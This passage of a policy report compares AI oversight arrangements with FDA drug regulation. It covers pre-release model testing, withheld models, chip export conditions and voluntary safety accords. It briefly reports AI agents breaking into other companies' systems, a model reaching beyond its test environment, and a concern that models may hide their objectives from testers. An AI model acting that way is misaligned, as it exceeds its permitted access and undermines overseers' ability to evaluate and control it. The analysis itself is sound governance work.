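Britain's bargaining position is weaker than the package suggests, though. In June 2025 the government warned applicants that its ability to speed up grid connections was "extremely limited". It had designated five AI Growth Zones by the end of January 2026, the newest in Lanarkshire, according to UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026). But Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported that figures obtained through freedom-of-information requests suggest the zones have not yet accelerated planning activity.

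Developers can also build elsewhere. OpenAI had planned Stargate UK with Nscale, a data-centre builder, partly in the north-eastern zone. In spring 2026 it paused the project, citing energy costs and British regulation, particularly of copyright, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. When an MP asked about the pause, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that energy pricing had not changed since the government announced the zone, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). If OpenAI would abandon a project over electricity prices and copyright, the government could not attach many further demands to the offer.

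### What the laboratories promised Britain

Stargate UK was based on a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Britain signed these memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December.

Anthropic agreed to explore how Claude could improve public services. OpenAI agreed to explore investing in British data centres and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools, planned an automated laboratory in Britain, and agreed to expand its safety research with the institute. The government mostly offered cooperation, such as helping to find uses for the companies' products and to develop infrastructure. It did not promise any of the companies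 a fixed sum or a site in return for safety tests.

None of the three memoranda is legally binding. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some goodwill when it next bids for public work. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can easily set aside even the part of an agreement that ministers most wanted to celebrate.

The AI Security Institute's access to models does not seem to depend on these agreements. It tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, when neither company had signed a memorandum. OpenAI also let it test GPT-6 Astra before release in 2026, months after pausing Stargate UK. The institute has other voluntary partnerships, including one with Microsoft announced in May 2026. The institute says that partnership covers testing for dangerous abilities and testing the safeguards against them.

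### When the British testers get a model

The AI Security Institute attracts developers mainly because its staff are skilled at finding weaknesses that a company can fix before criminals exploit them. The institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access for this work, including tools and details of safeguards that are not public. Out-Law reported that the government pledged £240 million for the institute in its 2025 spending review. *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026) quotes an industry executive who welcomed a further commitment of half a billion pounds for AI safety and security that October.

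This money can pay for better tests, but it gives developers no reason to submit models they would rather withhold. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the institute beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes it as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was a first for Anthropic's models. The narrower claim is safer because the government does not publish a full record of the institute's access. In January 2026 Narayan declined to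 tell Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had submitted their latest models, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind was known to have submitted Gemini 3.

This secrecy weakens public criticism, the only penalty a voluntary arrangement has. Parliament and the press cannot criticise a company for withholding a model if they do not know that it did so. Publishing a list of the models the institute received, with dates, would reveal no technical secrets and would make it easier to criticise a company that refuses.

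The European Union has had to wait too. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released the newer version. A tester who receives a model that late can still find faults but can no longer influence the release.

Access can also be too shallow to be useful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often give outside evaluators limited use of the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. A government that traded a privilege for testing would need to specify how much access, information and time evaluators get. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the agreement by providing a restricted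 version of the model for a few days.

Commentators quoted by TNW drew different lessons from the Mythos case. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted testing to be mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects Washington to increasingly treat its lead in AI as a security asset, and thinks it "unserious" for Britain to rely on the institute for more than another two years. The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

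The refusal shows that Britain had no benefit to withdraw, though one case does not prove that access is collapsing. Anthropic had signed a memorandum, but no grid connection, discount or contract depended on letting the institute test the model. A law could require testing before release in Britain, though a developer might then delay its British launch. Britain could instead offer its cheaper electricity only to data centres whose main users submit their models, so that refusing would at least have a financial cost.

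### Federal land in return for testing and security

President Biden's order of January 2025 made that kind of link. It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites for frontier data centres, defined as those capable of developing a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. Its text in the Federal Register set out what each lease should require.

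| Subject | What the company had to do | What the order left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute to support joint research and tests of models for national-security and other significant risks | Any pass mark, and any duty to delay or change a model that did badly |
| Security | Follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that protected model weights as well as buildings and equipment | The exact standards, which officials still had to select |
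| Energy | Secure enough new clean power for the data centre by the time it operated, matched to its use hour by hour | Which clean sources to use |

The evaluation term covered models that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and using the federal data centre only to serve customers. Applicants also had to describe the frontier training they planned to do there, which would have given officials early notice of large projects.

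However, the duty was much vaguer than the one on electricity. A company had to buy a specific amount of clean power, but it only had to agree to "facilitate" research and evaluations. If tests had shown that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, this term would not have stopped the company from releasing the model.

The security term was stronger because it required companies to follow the chosen standards. The Defense Department was also to issue regulations within a year to protect computing hardware at its sites. These were to require companies to meet the government's high-impact standards for cloud services and to set appropriate penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose substantially the same rules, and the Defense Department was to review them every year, which would have allowed them to be updated as new methods of attack appeared.

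Two features could have weakened the scheme. The departments did not have to impose lease terms that they judged inconsistent with their legal powers or with national defence, national security or the public interest. The order also allowed one company to own a data centre and another to operate it. Either might sign the testing memorandum but have no right to hand over a customer's model, unless the customer had agreed to this by contract.

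Unlike computing time, land gives a government leverage that grows after the developer signs the lease. Once the developer has spent billions of dollars on a data centre, it cannot move the building, so losing the lease would cost it much more than the site was originally worth. This gives the developer more reason to comply. But closing one of the country's largest data centres would also hurt the government, so fines for specific breaches would have been a more credible threat than eviction.

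Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, before any developer had built on federal land under its terms, so nobody found out how those terms would work. The Energy Department chose its sites that same week, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

The replacement order has no AI safety terms. It also dropped the clean-power requirement and supports gas and coal power for data centres as well as nuclear. The Energy Department still leases land and could put a testing or security clause in an individual lease, but the president no longer tells it to. A developer would have little reason to accept such a clause if other federal sites were available without one.

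### Chips with security conditions

A developer that dislikes the terms on federal land can rent or buy private land, but it has few alternatives to the best AI chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many of the steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies each, while each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

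The Biden administration tried to use this control in an export rule issued the day before the land order. The rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. A data-centre operator could get easier access by qualifying as a trusted user, which meant meeting standards for cyber, physical and personnel security and reporting to the US government. The most trusted companies could build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

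This was a real exchange of a privilege for a safety obligation. An operator that protected its data centres well could expand abroad faster than a careless rival, and it would lose that advantage if the government withdrew its status. The obligation was narrow, though. It could make theft of chips or model weights less likely, but it did not require developers to test what their models could do.

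The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Older controls stayed in place, so exporters still needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China and some other countries.

Later licence terms also dealt with the chips and their users more than with AI models. In January 2026 the department began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best. The seller had to show that American customers would not go short of chips, and an independent laboratory had to check the chips' performance. The buyer needed procedures for screening its own customers. A Chinese developer could meet all these conditions without evaluating its models for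 dangerous abilities.

Belfield's proposal to reserve the newest chips for developers under oversight would go much further. Developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs, and later they might have to submit a risk assessment or even get approval before starting. They would also report on their security, which could lead to binding standards. Auditors would monitor large data centres, for example by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. After independent tests, regulators could decide whether to allow a model's release.

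The burden would fall only on the handful of companies that can afford such training runs, and each does them only once or twice a year. Belfield wants other countries to be able to import the chips only if they run a similar system of oversight, so a developer could not escape by moving to a country with no rules.

The main objection is that computing power may be a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that the rules still affect only a few companies. That would limit the burden but also let more models with today's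 most worrying abilities escape oversight.

Belfield accepts that the proposal would be less compelling if developers became much more efficient or learned to spread training across many smaller data centres. It would still be reasonable to watch the largest training runs, because new dangers will often appear there first. Early tests could give governments a year or two to prepare before smaller developers catch up. The scheme would then work as a warning system, and governments would need other rules for the models that followed.

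American officials also lack the legal power to ration chips at home. Export law lets them control what leaves the country, but it does not let them stop an American developer from buying American-designed chips for a data centre in Texas. Rationing would need new legislation, and a Congress willing to pass it could instead require testing directly.

Export controls on models have already changed one developer's behaviour. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after raising concerns about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, though it suggested the weakness was narrow. To end the dispute, it then tightened its safeguards and offered the government wider early access to its models, according to ITPro. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

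The threat worked quickly because it put Anthropic's whole foreign market at risk, and money could not replace the government's permission. But the two sides settled the matter case by case, without published terms like those in Biden's land order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics to the narrower field of national security.

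That may also help explain Britain's difficulty with Mythos 5.1 a few months later. British officials fear that American developers are becoming protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports a worry in Britain that only Washington will get to review frontier models. There is no public evidence that the US government told Anthropic to withhold the model. But Anthropic needs Washington's permission to sell its models abroad, so it has a strong reason to satisfy American testers. Britain has no comparable power over the company.

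## Licences and exclusivity: what drug regulation shows

Unlike an AI developer, an American drug maker needs government permission, granted by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to sell its products at home. For decades the FDA has used this power to make companies pay for research into whether their own products are safe. Congress and the agency have also tried several variations on this exchange of permission for research, some of which worked badly.

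### What drug makers give and get

Before the FDA approves a new drug, the maker has to pay for clinical trials that provide "substantial evidence" that it is safe and effective. The maker must also admit inspectors, use a label the FDA has agreed to, and report side effects once the drug is on sale. In return, it gets the right to sell the drug and a period of market exclusivity, usually five years for a conventional new drug and twelve for a biological one, in addition to any patents.

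Congress added these duties after disasters. FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) dates the safety requirement to 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused harm in Europe.

The FDA's leverage comes from controlling access to the American drug market. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) puts American spending on prescription drugs at $723 billion in 2023. A maker without approval can't lawfully sell in that market, and most other rich countries ask for similar trials, so its alternatives to FDA approval are poor. The value of the privilege, V, is therefore close to the whole value of the drug.

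The rule also applies to every drug maker, so a company that spends years on trials does not fall behind a rival that skips them. When a government offers a privilege to one AI developer at a time, a developer that accepts the safety obligations can fall behind rivals that do not.

This leverage is strongest just before approval. Once a drug is on sale, patients and doctors come to rely on it, and the FDA (which drug companies partly fund through fees) finds it much harder to enforce the maker's remaining obligations.

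### Two ways to get studies in children

Doctors often give children drugs that companies have tested only in adults. To change this, Congress has since 1997 given six extra months of market exclusivity to companies that complete children's studies requested by the FDA. In 1998 the FDA issued a rule requiring such studies for many new drugs. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002 because the agency had exceeded its legal powers, but Congress wrote a similar requirement into law in 2003.

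| | Reward | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act | Pediatric Research Equity Act |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | No, unless the FDA waives or postpones the study |
| What the company gets | Six months of exclusivity | Nothing extra |
| Uses of the drug covered | Can go beyond the uses already approved | Approved uses only |
| Drugs for rare diseases | Included | Exempt, apart from some cancer drugs |
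| Label changes from this law alone, 1998–2024 | 261 | 838 |

The FDA attributes another 132 label changes to studies that fell under both laws. The requirement therefore played a part in 74% of the 1,313 changes over the period, and the reward in 30%. The remaining changes came from the 1998 rule and from public research on older drugs.

The requirement produced more, but slowly. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed 338 required studies of 166 drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies finished 24.3% by their original deadlines. The FDA extended the deadlines for more than half of the 222, by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, 92% of the studies were due, but companies had completed only 59.5%.

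Drug labels took an average of 5.7 years to add an approved use in children and 8.3 years to report that a drug lacked safety or benefit for them, so doctors learned of negative findings later. McGonigle and colleagues could not determine the reasons for the delays from public data, though one possible reason is that some studies in small children are hard to do. They also note that the FDA has few ways to enforce the duty to do these studies once it has approved the drug.

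The reward needs almost no enforcement, because a company gets the extra months only after completing the studies. But it is very expensive. *Labeling changes and costs for clinical trials* (Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2018) examined 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. Companies ran 141 trials with 20,240 children. The studies extended an existing use to more children in 29 cases, led to three new uses, and produced new safety information for 16 drugs.

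The trials for the median drug cost $36.4 million, and the extra exclusivity earned its maker $176 million after that cost. Patients and insurers paid for this because cheaper copies arrived six months later than they otherwise would have. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* reports that one study of three drug classes projected a cost of $430 million to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

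The reward also depends on how well the drug sells, mostly to adults, and bears little relation to what the studies cost or find. In *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024) estimated that the trials behind each of four extensions cost an average of $39 million. Revenue from the extensions ranged from $42 million for eribulin to $741 million for ruxolitinib, although eribulin's maker needed three trials and ruxolitinib's only two. Only dasatinib gained an approved use in children. The other trials were not necessarily wasteful, since doctors also need to know when a drug doesn't work.

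Sinha and colleagues suggest that the government fund the studies directly, or pay a fixed sum when a company completes them. Brennan (2018), in *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?*, quotes their argument that a fixed sum would save the public most on the best-selling drugs. But the money would have to come from a budget that lawmakers vote on. Extra exclusivity costs the public more but never appears in that budget, which probably helps explain why it has lasted.

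### Approval first, evidence later

The FDA sometimes grants the main privilege, permission to sell a drug, before the company has finished testing it. Under accelerated approval, created in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit such as longer life. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

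Patients have gained a lot from early approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. But the company earns money from the day of early approval, while the confirmatory trial costs money and could end the drug's sales.

In 2022 the US health department's inspector general checked how well companies were completing the trials required in exchange for accelerated approval of their drugs. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, had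 spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

Overdue trials were easy to detect, because anyone could check the due dates. The penalty was also severe, since losing approval ends lawful sales. The weakness was in the third condition for a working exchange, that the state must lose less by carrying out the threat than by tolerating the breach. Withdrawing a drug meant a long legal fight and angry patients, while officials could not identify anyone harmed by an overdue trial.

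Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long the fight could take. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because one trial had found that fewer treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial had not shown that their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one. The second trial, with nearly four times as many patients, found no significant effect on early births or the babies' health (Witten 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report*).

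On 5 October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval. The maker asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant one, then spent over a year on preparations, including disputes about documents. At the hearing, in October 2022, the company argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them outside the United States. The drug centre replied that it had looked for a benefit in higher-risk groups and found none. Witten records that the outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence didn't show the drug worked for its approved use.

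The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena on 6 April 2023, according to the Indian Health Service (2023). This was thirty months after the agency proposed the withdrawal and twelve years after it approved the drug. The company could lawfully sell Makena until then, so it had a reason to contest the withdrawal even if it expected to lose.

Congress gave the FDA more power in December 2022, too late to affect the Makena case. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, or within a set time afterwards. It can also set enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains. Companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of every year, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

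The first test of that procedure went better. The blood-cancer drug Pepaxto lost its approval seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawal, even though its maker appealed. Starting trials earlier also makes them easier to complete, because once patients can get the drug from their doctor, they have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo.

Other signs of improvement are harder to credit to the law. For cancer drugs, the average time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, but most of the second period came before the new powers. Part of the fall may also reflect how the average is calculated, because a drug approved in 2022 can appear in such figures only if it was withdrawn quickly. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* found that 54% of the 344 accelerated approvals granted by the end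 of 2024 had become full approvals, and companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13%. Most of the rest were less than five years old.

The new powers also do nothing if officials choose not to use them, or set the standard for approval too low. In a later review, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the HHS inspector general questioned three of 24 approvals. The FDA had granted all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Sarepta, which makes drugs for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, won accelerated approval for one drug in 2016, although treated patients had levels of a key protein below 1% of normal. Important FDA staff had wanted at least 10%. Sarepta has missed its deadline to confirm the drug's benefit and still sells it.

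Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, shows even more clearly how a regulator can struggle to withdraw an approval. A confirmatory trial missed its main target, but the FDA granted full approval for boys who could still walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that Sarepta stop shipments. Parents campaigned to get the treatment back, and the FDA again allowed it for boys who could walk.

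### Vouchers for a faster review

In 2007 Congress created another privilege, the priority review voucher. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher it can use on a different drug. The FDA then aims to review that second drug in six months instead of ten. Congress later extended the scheme to treatments for rare childhood diseases and for threats such as biological attacks.

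Companies can sell the vouchers, and a large firm will pay a great deal to start selling a popular drug four months early. Ridley, an economist who helped devise the scheme, reports in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (2017) that the first four sales averaged $200 million. Known prices for tropical-disease vouchers have since ranged from $60 million to $290 million, and recent ones have sold for about $100 million.

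The vouchers seem to have done much less for research than for the companies that won them. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, studied all 14 products that earned a tropical-disease voucher up to 2024. The FDA typically approved them about nine years after a country with the disease had first approved or used them. Benznidazole, a treatment for Chagas disease, earned a voucher in 2017 after being on sale in Latin America since the 1970s.

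Miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, is perhaps the worst case. A World Health Organization programme helped develop it in the 1990s, and India approved it in 2002. Knight Therapeutics, which acquired the drug in 2014, submitted existing studies to the FDA, won approval and sold the voucher it received for $125 million. An earlier owner had bought the drug for $8.5 million. The scheme did not require Knight to supply poor countries, and Goh and colleagues report frequent shortages since.

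Some vouchers did go to valuable new medicines, such as bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that the FDA approved in 2012. Patients in more than 150 countries have received about 800,000 courses of it. But public agencies and charities also helped pay for its development, so it's hard to tell how much the voucher mattered. The general fault is that Congress wanted new research but rewarded approval in the United States, which companies could obtain for old drugs.

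One privilege can also interfere with another. Stealth BioTherapeutics, a small company with a drug for a disease that affects fewer than 150 living Americans, planned to sell a voucher to pay for its confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the company would get the voucher only when the drug was approved, which conflicted with the FDA's new demand that trials be under way by then.

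### Discretion and the national priority vouchers

Ordinary vouchers go to any company that meets the conditions in the law. In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a national priority voucher program in which the agency chooses the recipients. A company with one of these vouchers gets a decision in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12, according to American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*.

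When the FDA announced its second group of winners, it said companies had agreed to make drugs more affordable, move manufacturing to the United States, or address other priorities such as unmet health needs. None of these is a safety obligation. The privilege may reduce safety if it leaves reviewers too little time to find problems.

The scheme lets the FDA bargain for things it has no power to demand. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, notes that the agency has admitted it has no legal authority to control drug prices. Congress never authorised the new vouchers. The FDA relies on its general authority to run drug reviews, according to Public Citizen, another consumer group. An official who wanted more safety research could use the same method, but would face the same legal doubts.

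The agency did not publish its considerations for choosing winners until January 2026, after it had picked 18 of the 22 drugs that CSPI had counted by June. China's science ministry also named its first AI champions before it published any guidelines. BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security* reports that some drug company chiefs said the commissioner might favour firms with ties to the Trump administration, while others feared that companies would stop criticising its policies.

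Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, complained that the FDA's political leaders had made almost all the approval decisions themselves and that the agency had not released disclosures for eight senior reviewers, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Commissioner's Priority Voucher Program 'Shrouded in Secrecy,' Democratic Rep Says*. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states instead that scientific staff make independent recommendations, a council of officials discusses them, and the usual drug centre makes the final decision.

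Faster approval has helped some patients. The FDA quickly approved a combination of two drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that had cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial. But BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* found that the reasons for choosing other voucher winners were unclear, so outsiders can neither prove favouritism nor rule it out. At a public hearing in June 2026, Schiller (2026), in *Comments on the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, urged the FDA to set clear rules for selection and review.

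Clear rules would leave officials less room to do favours, but the tropical-disease vouchers show that companies can meet a clear rule without serving its purpose. An official with discretion could have refused a voucher for a drug from the 1970s. A government that offered AI developers a privilege for "completing a safety evaluation" would have to choose between a fixed definition, which might reward tests the developer had already done, and a flexible one, which would let officials reward their friends.

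### Is a frontier model enough like a drug?

Many people have proposed an FDA for AI. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on a minimum set of experiments. They argue that simply copying it would suit frontier AI badly because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody knows how likely the worst harms are, harm can spread beyond the user, and several companies may contribute to one system. They leave open the possibility of licensing later, because they think better tests and experience with other AI rules could remove some of these obstacles.

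Defining the product is still difficult in 2026. A pill contains the same substance in every pharmacy, but a developer can change what a model does by adding tools or removing safeguards. A regulator would have to decide whether versions such as Claude Gov, or the Mythos model with relaxed safeguards, needed a new licence.

Drug law offers a partial model for licensing AI, because the FDA approves drugs for particular uses. In 2011 it withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer but left the approvals for other cancers in place. An AI regulator could likewise license a model for general use and require a new application before the developer relaxed the model's biology safeguards. But doctors may still prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and people mostly use chatbots for things nobody tested in advance.

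Some proposals avoid the problem by regulating something else. Haydn Belfield's plan to ration the newest chips starts from the size of a training run, which officials can measure before a product exists. Dean Ball's scheme would certify the developer. Both still need a safety standard, and the comparison with drugs is weakest on that point.

Drug regulators can count deaths, heart attacks or premature births in two groups of patients. AI regulators have no such count for catastrophes caused by AI, so tests of dangerous abilities work like surrogate endpoints. A model that answers hard questions about viruses might help someone make a weapon, but its test score does not measure how much it would help or how many people would try. Makena's second trial exposed the weakness of the first, but nobody can run a confirmatory trial to find out whether a model's score predicts its use in a biological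 attack.

Measurement can also get worse if models become better at hiding their objectives, as Anthropic warned its investors. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug cannot detect that it is being tested.

Regulators can measure narrower things, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards, or whether novices with the model do better than novices without it at a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. A licence could depend on these results, but it is harder to decide whether to grant one when the results are unclear. The FDA refuses approval if a maker can't show that its drug is safe and effective, but AI developers sometimes can't rule out that a new model has crossed a danger threshold. A regulator that demanded proof that a model would never contribute to a catastrophe would block every frontier model, while one that only required developers to have found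 no clear evidence of danger might block none.

Belfield's proposal depends heavily on solving this, since it would let regulators block a release. The Senate bill on unsafe models does too, because someone has to define "unsafe".

### Testing before sale and stopping it afterwards

AI already has a weak form of pre-sale trial. Developers voluntarily give government testers access, for up to 30 days under the American order of June 2026. Even the FDA's fastest promised review, for national priority vouchers, is one to two months, and it covers only the results of trials that may have taken years.

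A licence would let a regulator insist on access and inspect a developer's own test data, as the FDA can with drug trials. It would probably also lead developers to plan their tests earlier. The FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act* reports that companies now routinely plan children's studies early in a drug's development, which they rarely did before the two laws.

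Regulating AI models at the point of sale may be too late. An unapproved drug in a warehouse harms nobody, and a company needs the FDA's permission even to begin testing it on people. But an AI developer can use a new model internally long before customers see it, and a thief could copy the weights. Belfield's plan, unlike China's registration of public chatbots, addresses this by starting oversight before training. Amodei proposed in November 2026 that government should be able to block risky training.

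The ability to stop sales carries over to AI better than the other conditions do, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers. Anthropic suspended two models for all users during the export dispute of June 2026. But the government acted under export law, and it still has no general power to keep an unsafe model off the American market, though the Senate bill would create one.

No government can recall a model once the developer has published its weights. Even when the FDA withdrew approval of Makena, it acknowledged that distributors already had some of the drug. Those supplies would run out or expire, but people can keep copying and running a downloaded model indefinitely. Regulators therefore have to enforce all of a licence's safety conditions for such a model before its release.

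Market exclusivity, the other half of the drug maker's reward, would be worth little to AI developers. Six extra months of exclusivity are worth hundreds of millions of dollars to some drug companies because a successful drug can sell for many years and loses much of its market as soon as cheap copies appear. A frontier model usually loses customers to a newer and better model, which a ban on copies would not prevent. A government could protect a developer from better models too, but it would then be granting a monopoly over AI progress in return for some tests.

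The FDA's process for withdrawing a drug is also too slow for AI. Even the faster procedure took seven months for Pepaxto. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within about three months of the export dispute over Mythos 5. A developer that could keep selling a model during an appeal might therefore replace it before the regulator decided.

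## Voluntary accords without a stated price: the United States in 2026

The safety agreements that AI developers made with the US government in 2026 have no published penalty for breaking them, whereas an American drug maker that skips a required trial risks losing its licence, even if the penalty comes slowly. Officials did not publicly offer a particular benefit for signing the agreements. But the administration was helping these companies in other ways, and they may have made their promises in return for that help, under an unwritten understanding.

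### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body once called the AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover research and testing before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

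The testers look for abilities and risks that matter to national security. Developers often give them models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model could do for someone who got past its filters. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. This helps developers too, because private testers usually can't check a model's answers against classified information about weapons.

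NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay a release. It describes the tests as supporting "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide whether to fix a fault and whether to delay the release. Officials' early access under the June 2026 order is also voluntary. The rules for that access were still secret on 9 September, when a group of advocates urged Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish them. Without the rules, outsiders can't tell what officials are supposed to do after a bad result.

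A developer might still think it unwise to refuse, because officials had other ways to apply pressure. Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, noted in May that the administration was using federal contracts to influence developers. Anthropic offered officials wider early access to its models to end the export dispute that began in June.

The testing agreements have also lasted longer than Biden's order on federal land. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI kept the two agreements from 2024 and renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities. One likely reason is that the government wants the results for itself. According to NIST, the agreements are partly meant to provide a clear understanding of international AI competition, which even an administration with little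 interest in safety would want.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed several embarrassing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and Meta had disclosed that a model reached beyond its test environment. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

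Trump signed the Accord on 29 September with six executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The commitments fill about a page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. The commitments consist of four "layers", for which the companies agreed dates in December.

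| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
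| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer is broader than many AI rules because it starts during training. China's registration system, for example, does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

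The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. A company could design a weak check for biological risks, run it as designed, and get a good report. The minimum standards due in January might prevent this, but they are also internal standards.

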